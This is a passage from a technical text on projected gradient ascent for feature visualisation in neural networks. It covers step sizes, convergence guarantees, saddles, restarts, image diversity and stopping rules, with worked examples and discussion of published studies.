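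One can add a convex term to the objective if the term is constant on the permitted set. On a sphere, this gives a second proof of the step-size limit 1/L. The function f + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex, and on the sphere it differs from f only by a constant. A step of size s on this function gives (1 + sL)x + sg, which rescales to the same image as a step of size s/(1 + sL) on f. As s runs from zero to infinity, s/(1 + sL) runs from zero to 1/L. Every step size below 1/L is safe for f because the corresponding s is safe for the convex function.

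### Power iteration and the speed near a maximum

For f(x) = ½xᵀHx on the unit sphere, the gradient is Hx, and the loop is

x ← (I + ηH)x/‖(I + ηH)x‖.

This is power iteration, a standard method for finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix, applied to I + ηH. Each round multiplies the component of x along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by 1 + ημ, then rescales the image. If no eigenvalue is negative and the two largest are μ₁ and μ₂, then in the long run each round multiplies the size of the rest of the image, relative to the component along the leading eigenvector, by (1 + ημ₂)/(1 + ημ₁).

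The table below lists the factors for eigenvalues 3 and 1. The last column gives the number of rounds needed to reduce the error ratio by a factor of 1,000.

| η | Factor per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.846 | 42 |
| 1/3, which is 1/L | 0.667 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| No limit | 0.333 | 7 |

The best step here is far above 2/L. The factor cannot fall below μ₂/μ₁, so convergence is slow at every step size when the two eigenvalues are close. If we ignore its linear term, Berkes and Wiskott's neuron with leading eigenvalues 6.56 and 6.54 would need about 2,260 rounds for the same reduction, even in the limit of large steps. The activation approaches its maximum much sooner, since the two eigenvectors differ in activation by only 0.3%.

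Negative eigenvalues make large steps unsafe. If the eigenvalues are 1 and −3 and η = 2, the factors are 3 and −5. The loop then amplifies the pattern with eigenvalue −3 most and ends up alternating between the two images that minimise f. In this example, any η below 1 leads to the maximum from almost every start.

The same calculation gives the speed near a maximum of any smooth f on a sphere. Let x be the maximum, λ its Lagrange multiplier, and w an eigenvector of the curvature along the sphere, with h = wᵀHw. Move the image a small distance δ from x in direction w. The next step leads to approximately (1 + ηλ)x + (1 + ηh)δw, and rescaling divides this by 1 + ηλ. So each round multiplies the error by

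(1 + ηh)/(1 + ηλ).

For small η, the factor is below 1 exactly when h is below λ, which is the second-order condition for a strict local maximum. In the two-maximum example with η = 0.5, the factor is 1.5/2.75 = 0.55 at the better maximum and 0.67 at the worse one.

Vu and Raich prove this rate for least-squares problems on the unit sphere and give a distance from the solution within which it applies. For f(x) = −½‖x − (0.5, 0)‖² with η = 0.5, their formula gives a distance of 0.15, or about 8.6° on either side of (1, 0), but the loop reaches (1, 0) from every point of the circle except (−1, 0).

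In a ReLU network without biases, H is zero while the set of active neurons stays the same, and λ = f(x)/ρ². The factor is then 1/(1 + ηf(x)/ρ²), so a raw step size that works for small inputs can be too small for large ones. For an image with norm 64 and activation 50, η = 0.1 gives a factor of 0.9988, and reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 5,700 rounds. With η = 82, the same reduction takes 10 rounds if the steps don't change which neurons are active.

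When the constraint set is a box, a pixel that is at its upper bound in the final image, with a positive derivative there, settles at that bound after finitely many rounds. From some round on, each step moves the pixel's value past the bound, and clipping sets it back to exactly the bound.

### When the image itself settles

The ascent inequality implies that the squared distances between successive images have a finite sum, so the steps shrink to zero. This does not guarantee that the image converges. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have squares with a finite sum, but their total length is infinite. On some infinitely differentiable functions, a run can follow a ridge that spirals towards a circle without converging to a point.

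The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property excludes this. Let Δ be the difference between the activation at a stationary point and the activation at x. For the projected loop, the property can take the form

‖G‖ ≥ cΔ^θ

for all x near the stationary point with positive Δ, where c is a positive constant and the exponent θ is at least 0 and below 1. So the gradient mapping cannot become small much sooner than the remaining gain does.

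The simplest case is θ = ½, where ‖G‖² ≥ 2μΔ for some μ > 0. At η = 1/L on a convex set, each round raises the objective by at least ‖G‖²/(2L) ≥ (μ/L)Δ, so it multiplies Δ by at most 1 − μ/L. Each step has length at most √(2Δ/L), and this bound also shrinks geometrically. The total length of the steps is therefore finite, and the image converges.

Richtárik and colleagues prove this geometric rate under a version of the condition that applies to the whole set C. That version requires every stationary point to be a global maximum, so it fails in the two-maximum example. For trained networks, only the local version is plausible.

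If θ is above ½, the image still converges, but more slowly. For example, suppose a pixel lies between −1 and 1 and f(x) = −x⁴. Near the peak at 0, the gradient has size 4Δ^¾, so θ is ¾. With η = 1/L = 1/12, a run starting at x = 1 reaches about 0.12 after 100 rounds and about 0.012 after 10,000, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce the distance to the peak only by a factor of ten.

Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter used the property in 2013 to prove convergence for a broad family of methods that includes projected gradient ascent. Their theory covers semi-algebraic functions and sets, which are those that can be described with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Balls, spheres and boxes are semi-algebraic sets. The theory also covers the larger "tame" class, which includes networks built from sigmoids. For a smooth tame network, a run on a sphere with a fixed η below 1/L converges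 to a single stationary image. The theorem doesn't give c or θ for a particular network, so we can't use it to predict how long the run will take.

### A saddle that catches random starts

Without constraints, gradient descent with a small fixed step and a random start avoids strict saddles with probability one. (A strict saddle is a stationary point with a direction in which the objective improves to second order.) One might expect the same of the projected loop, but Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn (2018), in *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization*, show that a single linear constraint is enough to break the result. With the sign changed for maximisation, their example is

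f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂e^(−x₁² − x₂²) − ½x₂², subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

The activation f and its gradient are both zero at the origin. Moving from there into the permitted region increases f, for example to 0.03 at (−0.3, −0.3), so the origin is a strict saddle.

At a point (t, −t) on the edge of the permitted region, with t positive, the two components of the gradient add up to t, so the gradient points out of the region and the projection returns the image to the edge. Along the edge, f is highest at the origin. With η = 0.5 and a start at t = 0.5, t falls to 0.30, 0.12, 0.034 and 0.009, and the loop converges to the saddle.

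Nouiehed and colleagues prove that for every fixed step size below 2/3 there is a small square of starting points, with one corner at (0.5, −0.5), from which the loop converges to the origin. The square has positive area, so a random start can fall inside it.

Without a constraint, a small gradient step maps different points to different points and cannot squeeze an area onto a curve, so the starting points that lead to a strict saddle have zero area. Projection onto the edge of a half-plane, a ball or a box squeezes an area onto a curve, and here that curve leads to the saddle. A sphere has no such edge, and Nouiehed and colleagues cite a result that gradient descent along a smooth surface converges to local minima when all saddles are strict. But escape can be slow even where a random start avoids saddles with probability one. They also cite an example in which plain gradient descent takes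 exponentially many rounds to leave a saddle.

They conjecture that adding noise would not help the projected loop in general. It probably would help in their example, because noise could push the iterate just across the origin to (−t, t), where the gradient points into the region and the loop climbs away from the origin. Random shifts of the image could provide that push.

The second-order test of a finished image is harder with a box than with a sphere. On a sphere, it is an eigenvalue problem. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that even an approximate version is NP-hard for general linear constraints. In a box, the difficulty comes from pixels that sit at a bound and have a zero derivative, because they can move in only one direction. If every pixel at a bound has a non-zero derivative, the test involves only the other pixels and is again an eigenvalue problem.

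### Kinks and noise

Most of these results assume a finite L, which a ReLU network does not have across its kinks. An example is the single-pixel function f(x) = −|x − 0.3|, which a network can build from two ReLUs with negative output weights. With η = 0.1, a run from 0.55 goes to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, and then alternates between 0.35 and 0.25. As long as the run stays in the interior of the permitted range, ‖G‖ is 1 in every round, so no 1/T bound can hold. A fixed step can jump over the peak forever because the slope jumps downward there. Kinks where the slope jumps upward, as in max(0, x), do no harm, since the function is locally convex around them. Deep networks usually have both kinds of kink, since they apply negative weights to the outputs of ReLUs.

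Random transformations of the image cause a similar problem even when f is smooth. In the earlier example, f(x) = −5(x − 0.3)², adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each gradient leaves the pixel scattered around 0.3. The standard deviation of the scatter is 0.1 with η = 0.1 and 0.023 with η = 0.01. The smaller step reduces the scatter but takes many more rounds to get near the peak.

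Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, allow for both kinks and noise. Their step sizes must decrease, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. A step of η/t in round t meets both conditions, but the η/√t schedule that worked in the earlier one-pixel example does not, because its squares sum to infinity.

Under these conditions, every limit point of the run is stationary with probability one. A limit point is an image that the run keeps coming arbitrarily close to. At a kink, "stationary" means that some weighted average of the gradients at nearby points satisfies the resting condition. The proof follows the continuous path that the loop approximates when its steps are tiny, and shows that the activation rises along this path until the path reaches a stationary point. The argument works for functions whose graph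 consists of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly. Davis and colleagues show that these functions include networks built from ReLUs, exponentials and logarithms. They also extend the result to a method that allows any closed constraint set, convex or not, and includes the projected loop as a special case.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for smooth functions. It gives no convergence rate, and the run could have more than one limit point. The definition of stationary also admits some poor images. For example, 0 is the worst point when maximising |x|, but it counts as stationary because the nearby gradients, 1 and −1, average to zero. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent on a Generic Definable Function Converges to a Minimizer* (2021) reports a stronger conclusion for generic functions, a class that leaves out exceptional cases. It is hard to see how to check whether a particular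 trained network is an exception.

Even when f is smooth, noise makes convergence much slower. Davis and colleagues quote a rate of T^(−1/4) for the expected length of the gradient after T rounds, whereas without noise the smallest gradient falls in proportion to T^(−1/2). With noise, reducing the gradient tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds, rather than 100 times.

The theorem also assumes that the program computes a valid gradient on average. Backpropagation can violate this assumption at a kink. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, so its derivative is 1. But most software sets the derivative of ReLU, max(0, x), to 0 at x = 0, so backpropagation returns 0 for the whole function there. Gradient ascent started at that point would never move, although a random start almost never lands on such a point.

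Programs more often fall outside the theorem in other ways. Among those described earlier, the programs by Dai and colleagues and by Linse and colleagues do not step along the gradient of a fixed objective. Olah and colleagues used Adam with a fixed learning rate, and the theorem covers neither.

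## Starting points and restarts

The convergence theorems guarantee at most that a run ends at a stationary image, and the starting point determines which one. The set of all starting points that lead to the same stationary image is that image's basin of attraction.

The two-pixel ReLU network from the section on the gradient step is small enough to map completely. On the circle of radius 1.12 it has three maxima, with activations of 7.16, 7.07 and 2.50. The circle splits into four arcs. The set of active hidden neurons doesn't change within an arc, so the gradient is constant there. On three of the arcs, the gradient g points in a direction inside the arc. The direction of x + ηg always lies between those of x and g, so a run can't leave the arc in which it starts, whatever the step size. On the fourth arc both hidden neurons are inactive, so the gradient is zero and x never moves.

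| Final activation | Starting angles | Share of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 7.16 | −63.4° to 18.4° | 22.7% |
| 7.07 | −161.6° to −63.4° | 27.3% |
| 2.50 | 18.4° to 116.6° | 27.3% |
| 0 (no movement) | 116.6° to 198.4° | 22.7% |

The best maximum has a smaller basin than the worst one, so the most common result of many runs need not be the best.

These shares assume that every direction is equally likely, which is true of Gaussian noise centred on zero. If we instead draw each pixel uniformly between 0 and 1, all starts lie between 0° and 90°. Then 16.7% of runs end at 7.16, 83.3% at 2.50, and none at the 7.07 maximum. A grey image, with both pixels equal, lies at 45° and always leads to 2.50.

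### Choosing a start

Uniform and Gaussian noise cover the sphere very differently, although they look alike on a screen. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5, which accounts for three quarters of its squared norm. In an image with hundreds of pixels, every uniform start therefore lies about 30° from plain grey, and any two are only about 41° apart. Two Gaussian noise images centred on zero are almost exactly 90° apart. Rescaling to norm ρ doesn't change these angles, but subtracting 0.5 from every pixel of the uniform noise before rescaling removes the difference.

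If the unit is a ReLU neuron with a negative bias, most noise images may leave it inactive, so the gradient is zero. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights of norm 2 and a bias of −3, with 784 pixels and ρ = 14. For a random start, the weighted sum of the pixels has a standard deviation of 2 × 14/√784 = 1, so it exceeds 3 in only about one start in 740. With nine random starts, there is a 98.8% chance that all of them have zero gradient, although the best permitted image has an activation of 25. Maximising the pre-activation avoids this problem.

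Starting noise can also remain in the finished picture. In a pixel box, a pixel that doesn't affect the unit has a derivative of zero and keeps its starting value. On a sphere, each rescaling shrinks such pixels a little, but this can be slow. In the earlier example with norm 64, activation 50 and η = 0.1, about 30% of the original noise remains after 1,000 rounds. Starting from faint noise avoids most of the problem if C is a ball, but on a sphere the first projection would usually scale the noise back up.

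Starting from a plain grey image adds no noise to the result and makes runs easy to compare across units. But many programs represent grey as the zero vector, which can't be rescaled to norm ρ. In most software, the gradient of a ReLU network without biases is also zero at that point.

Starting from plain grey causes a further problem in convolutional networks. They apply the same filters everywhere, so every position in a plain image gives the same result. The gradient of a channel's mean is therefore the same across the image, apart from effects at the borders and the checkerboard described earlier, and the first steps mostly change the overall colour. Adding a little noise to the starting image breaks this symmetry. It also lets restarts give different results, since every run from the same grey image follows the same path, up to rounding errors.

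The search can start from a photograph in the dataset. The photograph usually activates at least part of the network and provides a sensible layout of colours and shapes, but the result may reflect the photograph as much as the unit being visualised.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) deliberately chose starting images to influence the result. They used CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they grouped the roughly 1,300 training images into ten clusters by the network's activations, then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. Each average started one run. For the class "bell pepper", different starts produced red, yellow and green peppers. For "movie theater", they produced both rows of seats and the front of the building.

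To test how the starting image affects the result, they also blended two photographs from different clusters in eight intermediate proportions and started a run from each blend. The runs usually ended at one type of picture or the other, not a mixture, as expected if a boundary between two basins lay between the photographs. But some photographs didn't lead to pictures of their own type. Starts with stuffed or cut-open peppers gave whole peppers, perhaps because whole peppers are more common in the training data and have a larger basin. In a hidden layer near the output, a white photocopier and a truck both led to something like a yellow dog.

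The results depend on both the starting point and the unit. Nguyen and colleagues used random shifts and a smoothness penalty instead of a fixed norm, so the basins in their method may differ from those of the projected loop.

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, tested good and bad starting photographs more systematically. Instead of gradients, they used a genetic algorithm to vary the input codes of an image-generating network. For 100 units in each of four CaffeNet layers, they compared starting from the 20 ImageNet photographs that excited the unit most, 20 from the middle of the ranking, and the 20 that excited it least. In the second convolutional layer, the choice made no difference to the final activation. In later layers, better photographs led to somewhat higher activations within the limited number of images each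 run could try. Poor starts improved at least as much as good ones, which suggests that they were not stuck in poor local maxima.

**Scaling the start into C.** Any starting point should satisfy the constraint before the first round. Suppose f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, C is the unit circle, and a program starts at (10, 0), where the activation is 30. With η = 1, the first step leads to (13, 4), which projects to (0.956, 0.294), with an activation of 4.04. Because the activation has fallen, the program stops and returns the point with the higher activation, (10, 0), which is outside C. Scaling the start to (1, 0) first avoids this problem.

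### Nine starts in 2009

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues found early evidence that the starting point matters little, in an experiment on deep belief networks and autoencoders. For each unit, they ran projected gradient ascent from nine starting points drawn uniformly at random and kept the image with the highest activation. The networks had three hidden layers and were trained on either 2.5 million distorted digits or 100,000 natural image patches of 12 × 12 pixels.

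Most starts produced similar patterns, and the final activations were also close together, even though a third-layer unit's activation is a highly non-convex function of the input. The researchers wrote that either they were "consistently lucky" or the activation functions of these units tended to be more "unimodal" (having a single peak).

They compared the results by eye. They showed the variation between starts for only four third-layer units of the autoencoder on each dataset, and gave no figures for the activations or for how similar the patterns were. The nine starts were also only about 41° apart from each other, by the calculation above, because each pixel was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The search could easily have missed maxima elsewhere on the sphere.

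Nine starts would be a small sample even if they had covered the sphere evenly. If 28% of all possible starts led to other maxima, all nine runs would still reach the same maximum about 5% of the time.

When Erhan and colleagues used larger patches, of only 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single optimum. They suggested that digits and small patches are simple distributions, and that a higher-layer unit trained on larger images may have no single simple description.

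Work on later networks supports this suspicion, but the pattern depends on the layer. In CaffeNet, Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable differences between pictures from different starts in the first two layers. From the third layer, the pictures differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they showed very different objects. Xiao and Kreiman compared ten random starting populations for each unit and found that the standard deviation of the final activation was below 10% of its value. The pictures differed pixel by pixel but shared colours and shapes. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that two runs have found the same maximum.

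### How many restarts are enough

If one start reaches the best maximum with probability p, then k independent starts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ.

In the earlier example with two maxima on the circle, p is 58%, so the probability that nine starts all miss the basin is 0.42⁹ ≈ 0.0004. If the basin is small, all nine starts are much more likely to miss it.

| Chance per start | Nine starts all miss | Starts needed for a 95% chance of success |
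|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.04% | 4 |
| 10% | 39% | 29 |
| 1% | 91% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

For small p, about 3/p starts are needed. In the two-pixel network, nine Gaussian starts all miss the best maximum about 10% of the time, and nine uniform starts about 19% of the time. Repeated runs from the grey image would always miss it, because they are not independent draws.

In practice, nobody knows p for a trained network, but the runs give a rough estimate of the chance that another start will lead to a new picture. If 20 starts lead to five different pictures, three of which appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of this chance is 3/20, or 15%. The estimate requires a rule for when two pictures count as the same, such as a maximum angle between them. It does not show whether an unseen picture would have a higher activation than the best one so far.

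A researcher with a fixed amount of computing time could try many starts for a few rounds and continue only the most promising. The activation after those rounds is a better guide than the activation of the starting image, which ranks the starts at 100° and 110° in the wrong order in the example with two maxima. After four rounds with η = 0.5, the order is right, with activations of 0.76 for the start at 100° and 0.64 for the start at 110°. In a deep network the ranking may take much longer to settle, especially if a run slows down near a saddle.

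### What to do with several maxima

Erhan and colleagues listed three options for a unit with several local maxima: average the images, keep the one with the highest activation, or display them all.

Averaging the two best images can give an image that activates the unit less than either of them. The quadratic neuron from earlier has an activation of 1.56 at both of its best images, (0.968, 0.25) and (−0.968, 0.25). Their average, rescaled to norm 1, is (0, 1), where the activation is 1.0, the lowest value on the arc between them. If the two best images were exact negatives of each other, their average would be blank.

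Averaging two best images sometimes works. Suppose a neuron's response is the sum of the squared responses of two striped filters whose stripes are identical except for an offset of a quarter of a cycle. Physiologists use this energy model for complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the light and dark bands fall. Every phase (stripe position) gives the same activation, and the rescaled average of two best images is another best image, with its own phase, unless the two cancel exactly.

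In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) tested units of VGG-19, an image classifier, by averaging images. They constructed six different images for each unit, averaged all 15 pairs, and rescaled the averages to the original norm. For units that detect a shape at a fixed place, the averages still produced high activations. For units that respond to a texture, activation dropped substantially, because averaging two shifted copies of a texture destroys it. The averages are therefore informative, but only if a researcher measures the activations they produce.

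Keeping only the image with the highest activation discards other maxima that may be almost as high. This seems sensible for measuring how strongly the unit can respond, but less so for finding out what it detects. Showing every result avoids having to choose, but many of the images may be near-duplicates, and together they may still not cover the full range of images that excite the unit.

### Searching for variety

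Restarts alone can miss the range of images that strongly excite a neuron. Real complex cells are unlikely to respond equally to every phase, so Cadena and colleagues simulated one whose response had a single maximum but stayed above 80% of it at all phases. Four of six runs from noise converged to the same striped image. A simple cell, which responds to only one phase, would give a similar result, so more restarts would give a misleading picture of the neuron.

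Their remedy is to optimise a batch of images together. Leaving out a term that favours natural-looking images, the objective is

maximise Σᵢ f(xᵢ) + κ × (smallest distance between any two images),

where κ sets how much variety counts. Each image keeps the same fixed norm, half the average for natural patches, so the permitted set is one sphere per image. The distance compares activations in the preceding convolutional layer instead of pixels.

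The smallest distance between points measures spread better than an average does. For example, if six points lie on a unit circle, the average squared distance between pairs is 2.4 whether three points sit at each end of a diameter or all six are evenly spaced. But the smallest distance is 0 in the first arrangement and 1 in the second.

For the simulated complex cell, κ = 2 spread the six images evenly over all phases. A much larger κ produced images that excited the cell less. Cadena and colleagues therefore tried a range of values and kept the largest one at which the average activation stayed above a threshold, set at 80% of the maximum for the simulated cell and 90% for networks.

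They applied this to all 256 units in one of VGG-19's middle layers, starting from white noise. Compared with κ = 0, the smallest distance between images grew by a factor of 2 to 100, while the average activation fell by no more than 10%. The same network with random weights gave much less variety, so the units' response to these different images came from training. The largest factors are hard to interpret on their own, because if the runs at κ = 0 reach nearly the same image, even a modest spread is many times larger.

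ResNet-50, trained on the same task, showed less variety in its early layers, and almost none of its units responded to a texture regardless of where the texture appeared. A single best image per unit would probably not have revealed this difference.

Ding, Tran and colleagues, in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), adapted the method to real neurons. They recorded thousands of neurons in awake mice viewing 5,100 natural images and trained networks to predict the responses. For each neuron, they first found the most exciting image, starting from Gaussian noise. They then made 20 copies of it, added different noise to each, and optimised the copies to differ as much as possible in pixel values while each kept at least 85% of the best image's predicted activation. They called the results "diverse exciting inputs".

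The 85% threshold applies to every image, which is stricter than applying it to the batch average. A batch of six with five images at 100% and one at 40% averages 90%, but it fails because one image is below 85%.

Ding and colleagues then showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the diverse images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, below the predicted 85%. The researchers had chosen neurons with high predicted variety, so the figure may not apply to neurons in general.

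They also tested whether any image near the best one would have done as well. For 318 neurons, they made control images that were closer to the best image than any of the diverse images were. Controls made by changing the best image in random directions produced 55% of the response to the diverse images, and controls chosen from natural photographs produced 63%. The diverse images therefore vary in particular directions that the neuron tolerates. For many neurons, one part of the image had to stay fixed while the other could show different crops of a texture.

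Starting all 20 images from the best one could bias the search towards its neighbourhood. Ding and colleagues repeated the optimisation for 97 neurons from white noise. The new sets were about as varied as the old ones, and resembled the same neurons' old sets more than other neurons' sets. This is a fairly weak test, since two sets could pass it and still differ in detail, but it makes it unlikely that the main patterns came from the starting image.

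### Agreement between seeds

A random seed fixes the numbers that a program draws, including the starting noise, but the same seed doesn't always give the same picture. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) shows six similar but different pictures for each of eight classes, made by running six searches from the same noise image with all settings fixed.

A likely cause is rounding, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. Small differences grow quickly near a basin boundary. In the example with two maxima and η = 0.5, each round multiplies a small deviation from the boundary by about 1.6, so a difference of one ten-millionth grows to about 0.1 in 28 or 29 rounds. Repeating a run is therefore an easy way to check how sensitive its result is to small differences.

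Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared results across seeds in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They visualised single channels from one layer and features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used five fixed seeds for each channel or feature, and penalties instead of a projection.

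Many of the autoencoder features gave consistent pictures. One produced diagonal strokes with every seed at all three denoising stages, and another produced a human figure at two of the three. Single channels were less reliable. One gave butterfly shapes at one stage, but noise that varied with the seed at the other two. Its activation reached 11.7, far above its normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, so a high activation did not indicate a stable picture.

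The seeds did not give independent starts, because each run began from an image that the diffusion model had generated while the researchers artificially amplified the same unit. Agreement between seeds could therefore come partly from the starting images. This seems unlikely for the diagonal feature, because the amplified images had no consistent diagonal structure. The generated starting images were still essential, since every run from random noise ended as noise in a test on six channels and six features.

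A fixed seed can also create false patterns. While tuning the amplification, Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a house-like shape for one channel, then found the same shape on unrelated channels with the same seed. Comparing different units under one seed can expose such artefacts, and comparing seeds for one unit tests whether its picture is stable. They judge both by eye, since there is no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is, and they don't report what share of features were consistent.

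Agreement between runs doesn't rule out tampering either. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone can alter a model so that runs from the usual starts end at an unrelated picture.

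## When to stop

A run usually approaches its resting point without reaching it exactly, so the program needs a rule for ending the run. Erhan and colleagues describe two such rules. When introducing the technique, they set a maximum number of updates. In describing their experiments, they say the updates continue "until the activation function does not increase by much anymore". A program can use both rules and stop when either is met, but neither passage gives a number, so readers can't repeat the runs exactly from these descriptions.

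### A fixed number of steps

The simplest rule is to stop after T rounds. This makes the amount of computation predictable, and Zhu and Cangelosi still name this rule as the stopping criterion in 2025. But a good T for one unit can be far too small for another. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018) reports that units in deeper layers generally needed more steps to reach a similar level of development. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) uses 3,000 steps of Adam for the image classifier GoogLeNet but only 800 for two other networks. In each case, it then refines the result with a few hundred steps of a second optimiser, L-BFGS.

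When the step length is known, the distance the image has to travel can determine T. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an attack that changes each pixel by 1 per step and keeps it within ε of its original value. The attack runs for the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 36 for ε = 32. This gives every pixel enough steps to reach its limit, plus a few extra.

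### A small gain in activation

Line 5 of the loop already applies the second of Erhan and colleagues' rules, with a tolerance ε:

stop if f(x′) − f(x) ≤ ε.

A suitable ε depends on the unit. At the same η, doubling the weights that feed the unit doubles both its activation and its gradient, so a small step raises the activation by about four times as much. A relative test reduces this problem. *Superiorization of projection algorithms for linearly constrained inverse radiotherapy treatment planning* divides the change in f by the larger of 1 and f(x), and requires the result to stay below 0.0001 for three rounds in a row. Using 1 as the smallest divisor avoids dividing by a number near zero, but makes the test absolute when the activation is below 1.

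The gain also depends on the step size. For a small step on a sphere, the gain is about η times the squared length of the tangential gradient. With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the test stops the run when the tangential gradient is shorter than about 0.1. With η = 0.001, it stops the run when the length is below about 1, and the run may still be far from a maximum.

### A false stop

For example, the activation f = ½(3x₁² + x₂²) equals ½ + cos²θ at angle θ on the unit circle. Its maximum is 1.5, at 0° and 180°, and its minimum is 0.5, at ±90°. Suppose the ascent starts at 89° with η = 0.1. Each round multiplies x₁ by 1.3 and x₂ by 1.1, then rescales the image to unit length.

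| Round | Angle | Activation | Gain in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 89.0° | 0.5003 | – |
| 1 | 88.8° | 0.5004 | 0.00012 |
| 7 | 86.8° | 0.5031 | 0.00089 |
| 8 | 86.2° | 0.5044 | 0.00124 |
| 25 | 41.3° | 1.0638 | 0.08317 |
| 43 | 2.5° | 1.4981 | 0.00075 |
| 52 | 0.6° | 1.4999 | 0.00004 |

A tolerance of 0.001 ends the run after the first round, at a third of the maximum. If the gain has to stay below 0.001 for ten rounds in a row, the run stops at round 52 instead, very close to the maximum, because the gain exceeds the tolerance in round 8. A longer step would also have avoided the early stop, since the first gain approaches 0.0024 as η grows.

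Waiting ten rounds does not help if the run starts slightly closer to the minimum. From 89.5°, the first eleven gains are all below 0.001, so the run stops after ten rounds with an activation of 0.502.

Only about 0.7% of random starts on the circle are this close to a minimum, but in an image most random starts can be. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and every pixel after the first has the same weight as x₂. On the unit sphere the activation is then ½ + x₁², and x₁² averages only 0.0001 over random starts. About 74% of runs would wrongly stop after ten rounds. Real units are more complicated, but a random image often contains very little of the pattern that excites a unit, so slow early progress is plausible for them too.

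A minimum number of rounds gives more protection against stopping too early. In *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, each search ran for at least 100 rounds and at most 1,000. In between, it stopped once the activation had changed by less than 0.001 for ten rounds in a row. The model neurons' activations ranged from about 1 to 10, so the tolerance was at most about 0.1% of the activation.

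In the 10,000-pixel example, a typical run is halfway to the maximum after 28 rounds, so a minimum of 100 rounds would prevent almost every false stop. With η = 0.01, however, a typical run would need about 235 rounds to get halfway and would still stop falsely at round 100, with an activation of about 0.505.

### Small movements and small gradients

A program can measure the movement of the projected image instead:

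stop if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ.

From 89°, the first round moves the image by only 0.0032, so a tolerance of 0.01 causes the same false stop. A small step size can also trigger the test before the search reaches a resting point. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes searches that limit each step to a length of 1 at first and halve this limit every 3,000 steps. After 21,000 steps the limit is 0.0078, so a movement test with δ = 0.01 would end every run there, whatever the gradient.

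Dividing the movement by η gives the length of the gradient mapping G. This removes most of the dependence on the step size, but ‖G‖ is also small near minima and saddles. It is 0.032 in the first round from 89° and 0.016 from 89.5°, so no fixed tolerance is safe for every starting point. Checking the curvature would catch this mistake, because the curvature along the circle is about +2 at 89° and cannot be positive at a maximum. Estimating it for an image takes several extra gradient evaluations, which is acceptable if the program does so only when it is about to stop.

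The length of the raw gradient g is the wrong quantity to test because, as Berkes and Wiskott point out, g is generally not zero at a maximum on the sphere. Only the tangential part of g has to be zero there.

In the false-stop example, the full gradient has length 1 at the minimum and 3 at the maximum. A program that stopped when ‖g‖ fell below 1.1 would stop immediately if started at 89° and never stop at the maximum.

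The raw gradient is a more suitable stopping test when penalties replace the constraint, because the gradient of the whole objective, including penalties, is zero at a smooth maximum. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) uses such penalties for a network that analyses brain recordings, and lists a minimal gradient or a fixed number of steps as stopping rules. In practice, it stops at 400 steps because the output hardly changed after that.

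On a sphere, the angle between x and g is a useful alternative. It doesn't depend on the step size or the scale of the unit, and it is zero at any maximum where the gradient points outward. But the angle is only 2° at the start of the false-stop example, so this test needs the same safeguards as the others.

With sign steps of fixed size, the movement may never become small. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial attacks in which each pixel has its own upper and lower limit. When an attack failed, the image often ended up alternating between two points on the boundary of the permitted set. On one classifier of small photographs, the cosine similarity between successive sign steps settled at about 0.7, so about 15% of the pixel values reversed direction in every round.

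The loop can stop when it returns to an image it has already visited, because without momentum or random transformations it would then repeat the same images forever. To detect a repeat, the program stores a short hash of each image instead of the image itself. Stopping this way cut the number of rounds by up to 96%, depending on the classifier, without changing which attacks succeeded.

An attack only has to find out whether the classifier makes a mistake, so it loses nothing by stopping in a cycle. In feature visualisation, a cycle shows that the current step size can make no further progress. The program could return to the best image so far and halve η, much as Croce and Hein's rule does. (Doldo and colleagues report that a fixed step often matched or beat that rule in attacks, so the benefit of halving is uncertain.)

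**Distance from a reference image.** *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images that differ from a unit's best image but still excite the unit. It plots activation and distance from the best image against iteration number, and treats a plateau in the distance as a sign that the images have stopped changing. A small change between consecutive iterations is stronger evidence, because an image can keep changing while its distance from the best image stays the same.

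### Agreement between restarts

Another test is to stop when the final images of k restarts lie within some small angle of each other. Unlike the other tests, this one can show that there are several maxima. But close agreement may only mean that the runs have not moved far from their starting points.

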